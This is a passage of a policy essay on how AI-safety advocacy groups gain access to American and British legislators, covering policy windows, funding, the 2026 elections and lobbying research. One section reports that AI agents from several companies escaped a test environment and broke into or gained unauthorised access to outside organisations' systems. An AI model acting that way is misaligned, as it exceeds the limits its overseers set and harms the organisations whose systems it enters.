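CAIP sometimes offered help that was much easier to use. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. An endorsement requires very little from an advocacy group, but Green-Lowe thinks legislators who receive none may conclude that experts do not consider the problem important.

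In May 2025 CAIP needed about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left, so Green-Lowe warned that without new funding it would have to lay off its whole staff at the end of the month. A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but now eight funders had refused, including Open Philanthropy and MIRI. By his account, none gave specific criticisms. They said they preferred other projects, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that they had heard CAIP was a poor use of money.

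Readers of the appeal suggested other reasons, such as hostile press coverage of people who fund AI policy work. The funders may also have had criticisms they were too polite to make. But staffers were still asking CAIP for advice, so its financial trouble is not evidence that Congress had lost interest in it.

### Can clumsy newcomers spoil access for everyone?

In 2023 many people working on AI safety in Washington feared that awkward or politically naive newcomers would damage existing efforts, and Wasil thought this fear was reasonable. The commenter who had come to Washington in 2018 admitted having been one of the "socially-inept" people and said such people were a serious problem. After Wasil's trip, rumours spread that he had acted without regard for anyone else, though he had consulted specialists first. He later wished he had written down and shared his reasons.

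The fear is plausible because staffers have little time to judge each group on its merits. If one visitor rants about killer robots, a staffer may ignore the next email about AI, even if it comes from a careful researcher. Oliver and Cairney quote an academic who gives a similar warning, that academics who treat policy work as a tiresome extra may make it harder for more serious colleagues to get access. Neither Wasil nor that academic describes an office that refused access for this reason.

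Wasil thought the people already in Washington had let a reasonable fear make them too dismissive. He wanted them to tell newcomers about particular mistakes and how to avoid them. Instead, he felt pressure to hide how worried he was about extinction. He acknowledged that without any gatekeeping, inexperienced people might write flawed bills, but thought his colleagues had gone too far the other way and discouraged people who could have written good ones. Green-Lowe gives an example of the harm caution can do. When legislators became alarmed about AI in the spring of 2023, he says, the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer them and no network to support one.

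Most documented cases of lost access have causes other than a weak proposal. Oliver and Cairney recall that the scientist David Nutt lost his post as a government adviser after publicly criticising Britain's drugs policy. Hall and Deardorff report that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress. Niels Bohr lost his access to Roosevelt on suspicion that he might tell the Russians about the bomb.

Leo Szilard's visit to James Byrnes in 1945 comes closest to a clumsy approach, because Byrnes disliked his manner. But the government's scientific advisers still considered a demonstration of the bomb less than three weeks later, so Szilard does not seem to have hurt his colleagues' chances of being heard. Officials rejected many of the ideas that Bowerman's team brought them, but still invited the team to write a chapter for the chief scientist's report.

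CAIP's history also counts against the strongest version of the fear, that inexperienced advocates do permanent damage to their access. Its four original volunteers had no political experience and were the kind of people others in Washington worried about. Within two years, congressional offices were asking the group for proposals. By then CAIP had hired three people with at least a decade's experience on Capitol Hill, who may have repaired some of the damage. But if the volunteers had permanently alienated many offices, even experienced lobbyists would have struggled to regain access so quickly.

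A weak proposal is more likely to prevent a follow-up meeting than a first one. Green-Lowe says that even very unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because humouring them is easier than offending them. He found that staffers gave blank stares and soon ended the meeting when CAIP talked about banning or pausing superintelligence research, but invited it back to meet more senior people when it talked about compulsory audits. ControlAI later persuaded many British legislators to support a ban, so the same request can get a very different response in another country or year.

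None of this rules out less obvious harm to other groups. When a staffer doesn't answer an email, the sender can't tell whether the staffer is busy, bored or still annoyed with an earlier visitor, and few staffers will explain. A researcher could learn more by interviewing staffers anonymously about groups they had stopped seeing and whether one bad meeting had affected how they treated the next group.

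A bad proposal could also do harm if officials adopt it. If Congress set the threshold for reporting chip sales far too low, a small office could receive so many reports of ordinary purchases that it missed an important one. The legislator who sponsored the rule would then have a much stronger reason to avoid the group that suggested it than an awkward first meeting would have given.

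## What opens and closes access over time?

A change of government can remove most of a group's contacts in a day, whereas after an awkward meeting it may lose access to only one office. Events can also open access. ChatGPT, for example, made dozens of busy congressional staffers willing to meet a stranger. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up subjects they have ignored for years. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s.

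### Kingdon's policy windows

Kingdon thought that problems, solutions and politics develop mostly independently. Officials notice a problem when a statistic gets worse, a disaster happens or an existing programme fails. Specialists work on solutions, often for years, and those that look workable, affordable and acceptable to the public tend to survive. Politics changes with public opinion, elections and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives people a chance to bring all three together. In late 2001, for example, the anthrax letters had made biological attack an urgent problem, manufacturers could supply smallpox vaccine, and hardly any politician would have opposed buying it.

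Kingdon called the people who make these connections policy entrepreneurs. They usually have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to, because a window may close before anyone can write a proposal from scratch. It can close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, they tried and failed, news coverage has shifted to other subjects, or the person who cared about the problem has left office.

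His model is about which subjects governments work on, but it also suggests whom officials will agree to meet. An official who suddenly needs an opinion on a subject will want someone to explain it, so an urgent problem alone should make first meetings easier to get. Continuing access should depend more on having a solution to discuss, and getting that solution adopted also takes political support. Once a law has passed, anyone can claim that a window must have been open. Meetings, budgets and votes are better evidence of an open window than a general sense that attention has grown.

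### The pandemic, FTX and ChatGPT

Covid-19 made officials want to hear from people who had studied pandemics before 2020. In Britain, it helped bring about the Lords inquiry into extreme risks. In Washington, the Biden administration published a plan in September 2021 to spend about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and disease surveillance. Congress never supplied close to that sum, although it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. Biosecurity specialists could point to a recent disaster and a costed plan, but too few legislators still wanted to spend the money.

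Guarding Against Pandemics, run by Gabriel Bankman-Fried, lobbied for pandemic funding. His brother Sam, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's biggest donors, helped pay for it. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Sam of fraud. Gabriel left the lobbying group, and several politicians gave away donations from Sam. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to projects meant to improve the long-term future, resigned together.

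The financial damage from FTX's bankruptcy is well documented. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a Californian group whose staff tested AI for dangerous abilities, promised to return $1.25 million. It is much harder to show that officials stopped meeting effective altruists, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 19 days after the bankruptcy, and so the scandal and the new interest in AI affected the same groups at almost the same time. Akash Wasil got his meetings in Congress about six months later, though some of the staffers who never answered his email may have ignored it because of FTX.

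ChatGPT also gave the companies that built such systems a reason to visit heads of government. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The official statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two months earlier, his government's white paper on AI had briefly described existential risk as high-impact and low-probability.

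### Britain's taskforce and the Politico reports

In June 2023 Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a £100 million taskforce. Hogarth had recently warned in the *Financial Times* against a race to "God-like AI". At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The guests included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. The taskforce then became a permanent AI Safety Institute.

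Politico reported in September 2023 that effective-altruist donors funded three of the four organisations the taskforce had just named as partners. CLTR was arranging for its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to work one day a week in the government department responsible for AI. According to a CLTR memo seen by Politico, the think tank had also presented a paper in Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers and two senior officials. The paper was about regulating the most advanced AI, and one of its ideas was to license the most powerful systems. The memo is good evidence of continuing access, even though CLTR wrote it, because it includes the officials' jobs and describes a specific paper.

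The following month, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on existential risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Some of the fellows worked for committees that would help write any law on AI.

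Critics raised two main objections. The first was that a few donors with strong views on AI, some with financial links to AI companies, were influencing policy in a way few voters could see. Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had reservations about existential-risk groups seeking secondments to government. He thought people with deep connections to the organisations they were trying to regulate could not be trusted to be fair and objective. Others worried that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. The second objection was that the fear of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and breaches of privacy. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called it a "really dangerous distraction".

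The British government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy. Whittlestone said she shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and had pushed for more independent experts at the summit. CLTR and CSER said they worked on near-term risks as well as distant ones. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Horizon said it existed to bring expertise into government and did not promote particular policies.

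Calling the funding "undisclosed" is only partly fair, since Open Philanthropy published its grants to Horizon. Outside bodies have also paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s, and in December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund another set of AI fellows. But a constituent reading a senator's bill is unlikely to search a foundation's grants database, and the practice is hardly reassuring just because companies do it too. The charge of neglect is strongest against the summit, which concentrated on the most advanced AI, and weaker against the taskforce, because nobody showed that its £100 million would otherwise have paid for work on bias or privacy.

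The British report documents access better than influence, which it mostly infers from people's jobs, funders and friends. It also claims that effective altruists broadly want superintelligence at all costs, which conflicts with its own description of people asking for licences. CSER's Haydn Belfield, who had taken part in the effective altruists' first meetings in London, gave a simpler explanation for the government's new interest. He was not sure the groups had got better at lobbying: "I just think the world's gotten worse." That fits Kingdon's model, though the groups also had a paper ready and someone they could lend.

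### New governments in London and Washington

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, so groups that had dealt with his advisers had to build new contacts. Labour kept the AI Safety Institute, probably partly because its staff were civil servants, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ControlAI began its briefings two months after the election, so it didn't lose contacts when the government changed. It could also press the new government to keep Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

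The change in Washington was sharper. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in January 2025. Trump's main adviser on AI was David Sacks, a technology investor. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, who complained that Sacks's interests were at odds with those of Trump's voters. Toscano wanted the president to listen to religious Americans, workers and child safety campaigners. If a conservative group had trouble being heard, groups that had worked with Biden's officials probably had little reason to expect better access.

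Congress stayed more open than the White House. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was still meeting staffers and suggesting additions to bills in spring 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, although the technology industry and many of Trump's allies had wanted the ban. A group with only White House contacts would have lost nearly all its access in January 2025, while one that had spent the previous two years meeting congressional staffers from both parties could keep working with them.

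### Money in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of super PACs then began to spend on candidates. These election committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the first advertisements from Leading the Future, which wanted a federal framework for AI to replace state laws. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, had meanwhile founded Public First to back candidates who wanted to regulate AI.

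According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. So people who made money from AI paid for a large part of both campaigns.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The attack initially helped him by drawing attention to his campaign, since he had been far from the favourite, but he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. CAIP had needed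 about $1.6 million a year, so Public First's spending on this one race would have funded it for more than nine years.

The defeat also hurt the winners, because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races undecided at the time of the count, while Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future had chosen many people in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence that its money changed the results. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) also reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most of the general elections.

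These figures do not show how many meetings the money bought. Public First spent heavily on Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and she may well take its calls. But the Democrats had set up the commission months before her primary, so the group probably backed her because she was already influential. Spending did not guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida, who then came out in favour of the kind of state regulation its funders opposed. NDTV Profit points out that access is worth more to a bill's opponents, because the bill must get through both chambers and past the president, while they need to block it only once.

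### Congress in September 2026

During the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted outside the limits set for them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* summarises the disclosures. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and one of Meta's hacked a company. Several legislators wrote to OpenAI asking for details.

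On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to speak out and that several people still working at the company supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff and included legislators who rarely spoke about AI.

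Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days, most of them Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel on one subject. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. But a senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who brought "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. The same legislator liked the proposal for a select committee because it could "do that work for me". Small groups can probably expect both reactions, since an alarming claim that gets them a meeting with one legislator may put off another.

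Luna and the others had little time, because the House had only four working days left before the November elections and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, sent members home a day early. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he had told CNN that rushing into regulation would lose the race with China. Ten representatives from both parties still wrote to the House leaders about what they called "warning shots". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they asked for immediate action on AI oversight and pointed to dozens of existing bipartisan bills.

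In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was writing a bill on "catastrophic risks" with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) predicted that senators from both parties would introduce an AI safety bill, possibly as early as the following week. Four days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in Cruz's committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. By 16 September the window for acting before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett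 and Gold, 2026).

Advocacy groups were asking for something tougher. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Senate leaders a letter on behalf of a long list of organisations (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and no federal law that would stop states from going further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Consumer Reports and Toscano's Institute for Family Studies, which had found allies after its disappointment with the White House. The letter specified types of rule but no agency, budget or threshold, which is enough detail for a senator deciding whether to support a draft but not for a staffer writing one.

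Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill unveiled on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The bill is quite precise about penalties, but the department that would enforce them does not exist yet, and the president would appoint its head. A president who disliked the law could leave the post empty, which would extend the pause and leave nobody to enforce it properly.

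In mid-September Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence, he told the United Nations that America would encourage it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week later he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors. The companies had kept their access to the White House even though their own systems caused the summer's alarm about AI.

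### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. As of 22 November, they had won at least 258 House seats, the largest majority since 1992 (AP, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). By 1 December, the margin was at least 259 to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Their Senate majority is 56 to 44, after the party's biggest midterm gain since 1958 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*).

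AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result mainly to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). This does not show that the election was a vote on AI, because people can call many things a major factor, and the question combined worries about extinction with worries about noisy data centres and electricity bills.

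The Democrats would still have to win over at least four Republican senators to pass most bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump had promised to veto bills from a Democratic Congress, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every Democrat voted in favour, they would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him.

They also disagreed about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a similar idea there because it would take work away from them. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not said what he thought. A select committee would let a small group concentrate on one set of specialised staffers instead of having to keep up with half a dozen committees that may each want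 a different bill.

Some Republicans wanted to act before the new Congress met. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte hoped the House would pass his summer bill before 3 January. The bill would give the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which tests AI systems, a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In early December WPXI found several bills and drafts in circulation but no clear agreement on which ideas would become law. New groups were still arriving, including Irreplaceable, which had just started a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt the most advanced AI development.

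### Who supplied the proposals?

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The charity has roots in effective altruism and has encouraged people to work in AI policy for years, so he had some reason to credit their efforts instead. However, the people who raised the alarm did not necessarily supply the proposals, and the dates suggest that many proposals came earlier.

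| Proposal | Sponsors | Known to exist by | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National framework | Obernolte | June 2026 | A testing centre in the Commerce Department |
| Audits | Six House members from both parties | July 2026 | Accredited independent auditors and a new official to oversee AI security |
| Catastrophic risk | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Late July 2026 | Testing for and reporting the worst dangers |
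| Kill switch | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | 11 September 2026 | A way for humans to shut an AI system down |
| Ban and pause | Sanders and Casar | Early September 2026 | No superintelligence, and a new federal department |

The first three were under way before Coxon said anything. In late July, Thune told Reuters that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while", according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The date of the Sanders bill is less clear. MeriTalk says he introduced it on 3 September, but a week later he was still promising to do so "soon". His office had probably released an outline by then. MeriTalk's report gives the companies' break-ins as the reason for the bill and does not mention Coxon, so Coxon seems to have drawn attention to the idea but not suggested it.

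None of this proves that small groups suggested it either. Independent audits were a central part of CAIP's model bill, and CAIP had regularly met many of the staffers responsible for AI. But independent auditors have checked companies' accounts for well over a century, so a legislator could easily have thought of applying the idea to AI. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly by its ability to disempower humanity, and ControlAI's British bill has a similar definition. ControlAI published that bill only on 7 September, but it also lobbies in America and could have discussed the idea with legislators earlier.

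The companies had their own proposals. OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules on 9 September, the day after Coxon's announcement. It also supported the Senate talks, which makes it more likely that the draft suited the company. But some employees of these companies endorsed the Sanders bill, which would ban something their employers were trying to build.

Insiders are also hard to separate from small research groups. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before he joined Anthropic, and MIRI had been giving much the same warning long before he did. In September 2026 legislators paid attention to the warning when it came from someone at a leading AI company. MIRI may deserve some credit for that, although a count of meetings would not show it.

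The most likely explanation is that the break-ins and the researchers created most of the urgency, while legislators chose from ideas that had been circulating in Washington since 2023. Small groups had helped to develop and explain those ideas, but so had companies, academics and congressional staff, and nobody outside congressional offices can say how much each contributed. Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation before the next shock, because there will be no time to think carefully afterwards. CAIP had done this, but it had nearly run out of money sixteen months before Congress started looking for bills.

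## Is it good proposals that win access, or money, contacts and public alarm?

Bowerman expected better proposals to win his team more access. But money, contacts or the luck of asking just after a public scare could also explain why officials listen to one group and ignore another. Each explanation predicts something different at each degree of access.

| If this matters most | First meetings | Continuing access | Uptake |
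|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | Little difference, because the official has read almost nothing yet | Officials ask back the groups whose drafts they can use | Sound, precise and feasible proposals do best |
| Money | Donors see more senior people | Donors keep their access while they keep giving | The richer side usually wins |
| Contacts | Introductions work better than strangers' emails | Access lasts until the contact leaves office | Sides with friends in the right posts win |
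| Public alarm | Everyone's requests do better after a scare | Officials lose interest as the news moves on | New laws follow frightening events |

These explanations are hard to separate because one advantage often brings another. A rich group can hire a lawyer to write its bill and a former staffer who knows the right people, and public alarm can bring in donations. Researchers therefore can't tell which advantage made the difference by comparing successful groups with unsuccessful ones, but they can isolate the effect of one advantage with an experiment.

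### An experiment with donors

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group with about 3.5 million members, wanted more representatives in the House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment as part of this campaign, which they describe in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). They sorted the representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill into 64 sets of three, matched on characteristics such as ideology, environmental voting record and years in Congress. They then randomly chose one office in each set to learn that its visitors gave money to campaigns. One office dropped out after an employee sent it the wrong email, leaving 191 offices.

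CREDO emailed each office's scheduler to request a half-hour meeting between about a dozen of its local members and the representative or, failing that, a senior staffer. It described the members as "concerned constituents" in 127 cases and "active political donors" in 64, with a matching subject line. All of them had donated to campaigns, so both descriptions were true. The email did not say who had received their money. If nobody replied, CREDO sent a single reminder.

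| Whom the office offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% (3 offices) | 7.8% (5) |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% (3) | 12.5% (8) |
| The member or any senior staffer | 5.5% (7) | 18.8% (12) |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% (55) | 48.4% (31) |

Mentioning donations more than tripled the chance of meeting someone senior. If it had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared less than one time in a hundred. The gap in the last row could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that mentioning donations raised the overall chance of getting a meeting.

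Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the label worked. Offices may have hoped for a donation, assumed that donors know more about policy, or assumed that a group that mentions donors cares more about its bill. The researchers also could not tell whether meeting someone senior helped the bill. Only nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, the same proportion of each group, and several of them had never answered CREDO's emails.

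It is encouraging for groups that do not donate that 43 per cent of offices agreed to a meeting after at most two emails from an organiser. However, the organiser was offering a dozen constituents in each district, which a research group with nine staff in one city cannot do. The experiment did not test visitors who were neither constituents nor donors. They might do worse, or better if the office badly needed an expert.

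Only 7 of the 127 offices offered "constituents" a meeting with anyone senior. Akash Wasil had a similar experience in Washington, where he met dozens of staffers but only two members of Congress. Many research groups cannot donate themselves, because American charities may not give to candidates. But their supporters can, and CREDO's email mentioned only personal donations, so a charity with a few rich backers might gain access through their donations.

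### What happened on 98 issues

A meeting with a chief of staff is worth little if it has no effect on policy. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied how often American lobbyists got the policy they wanted. To avoid studying only famous fights, they picked organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants on each issue by the outcome they wanted, and followed the issues for four years.

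The side with more resources won about as often as chance would predict. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47 per cent. On other measures, such as membership or the number of former officials on the payroll, the side with more won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time.

Defending the existing policy was much more useful. Nothing had changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, and on about six in ten after four years. When policy changed, large changes were more than twice as common as small ones.

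Money had so little visible effect partly because rich groups tend to face other rich groups. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. When the richer side was defending existing policy, it won six times out of seven. When it wanted change, it got some change in five of twelve cases, or 42 per cent, barely above the rate for all 98 issues. There are few cases here, but they suggest that money helps more in stopping a law than in passing one.

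These results do not show that money is useless. Lobbyists spend most where they expect a fight, so spending could help a great deal and still not correlate with winning. Existing policy may also reflect what rich groups won years earlier, and an issue that nobody could afford to lobby on could not have entered the sample. According to a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, money did not win these disputes but did guarantee a group a place in them. That fits the donor experiment, in which money improved the meeting but had no measurable effect on support for the bill.

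Contacts had a slightly stronger link with success. Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides did better when they had allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs and department appointees, though the correlation was never above 0.18 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Allies in the White House or the party leadership had no consistent link with success, often because both sides had some. The atomic scientists' success with Senator McMahon fits the finding about middle-ranking allies. But a committee chair may also join a side because its proposal is good or because it already looks likely to win.

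Attention from the press and government correlated even more weakly with change, at 0.11 after four years. This counts against public alarm as an explanation for uptake, although the measure covers all attention, not just sudden scares. Well-known issues also attract more opponents.

Baumgartner and colleagues did not grade the quality of proposals, so their study can't show how often good ones win. But good evidence did help on one of the issues they studied. A report found that taking sulphur out of petrol would cut harmful emissions much more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Environmentalists and carmakers both supported the idea, oil refiners struggled to argue against it, and the government issued the rule. The carmakers presumably also wanted to avoid redesigning their engines.

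Groups worried about existential risk nearly always want a change in policy, so these odds are against them. Lobbyists had already been working on two-thirds of the 98 issues for at least two years when the study began. CAIP ran short of money about a year after publishing its model bill, and most bills would have failed in that time, whatever their quality.

### Were there too few requests?

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether they lack proposals or people to promote them. Evidence from 2023 gives good support to the view that they lacked proposals. In April of that year, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that two years earlier he had found it hard to name policy goals that would clearly help. He worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving his own opinions. He now had twelve ideas, including licences for developing the most powerful AI, testing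 by independent auditors, a register of advanced chips, and a switch for shutting down large computing centres in an emergency.

He called all of them tentative. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for a government to carry it out straight away, though experts had started drafting. He also warned that his short post would not tell readers exactly what to advocate. A month later Wasil began meeting congressional staffers, many of whom asked him for a draft bill.

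One reason for the shortage was that well-meant policies might make things worse. Muehlhauser had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories a year earlier, but now leaned against them because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He left international agreements off the list because he had not seen one he expected to be both feasible and effective. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh likewise reports that some proposals look great at first but fail when someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

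The main objection is that officials often ignore proposals that are ready. Specialists have wanted compulsory screening of DNA orders for years. It is fairly cheap and easy to explain, and the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned it, but American law still did not require it as of July 2026. CAIP had a complete bill, but nobody is known to have introduced it. Broad ideas were not scarce in 2023 either. A forum that reposted Muehlhauser's list also linked to a "list of lists" of AI policy ideas for governments.

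### Or too few people making them?

Jason Green-Lowe of CAIP argued in 2025 that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, so many good ideas had nobody to take them to officials. He listed eleven of these "orphaned" policies. For one of them, researchers had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Five years later, he wrote, nobody had drafted the clause for a company's charter or tried to persuade a company to adopt it.

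*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In the author's experience, at least a third of the policymakers at international forums do not know that serious people are worried about it. The author estimates that the United States has 3.6 researchers per advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher.

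Small research organisations seem to get few of the meetings with policymakers in Europe. A campaign group counted 97 meetings about AI with senior people at the European Commission in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society had 12 and academics had one. Small groups may have asked for meetings less often, so the count does not prove that the Commission turned anyone away. The head of CeSIA thinks it is common for groups not to ask. Colleagues would say that an institution was "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023.

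The essay also reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A search for exact words misses submissions that describe the same danger differently, and a reader pointed out that about 7 per cent of the submissions raised something like a loss of control over AI. The submissions come from people writing to governments, so they are indirect evidence of what governments believe.

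The head of CeSIA admits to having "skin in the game", as does Green-Lowe, who was looking for donations. The ratio is also weak evidence, because nobody knows what the right one is. If the available proposals are unsound, tripling the number of advocates would spread bad ideas faster.

Other critics think raising awareness can backfire. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that people who learn how powerful AI could be, but aren't given a concrete proposal, may try to build it first, as the founders of OpenAI did. The head of CeSIA partly agrees but thinks advocates now have plenty to ask for, such as proper enforcement of the European Union's AI rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, fears that governments acting too early would lock in bad rules. The reply to Ball is that inaction is far more dangerous if the chance of disaster is about one in two, but someone who puts the chance at one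 in a thousand has no reason to accept that.

The events of September 2026 were a partial test and supported neither side. Congress had public alarm and several proposals, but lacked time and agreement. The head of CeSIA, whose essay came earlier, could answer that few legislators cared enough to give anything up, which is part of political will in the essay's sense. That may be true, but if every failure counts as a lack of will, no failure could be evidence that something else was missing.

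### Leaving out the main danger

Many advocates raise awareness of AI without mentioning extinction. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, named no particular risk in a joint submission to an international consultation. They worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own, which named the risks.

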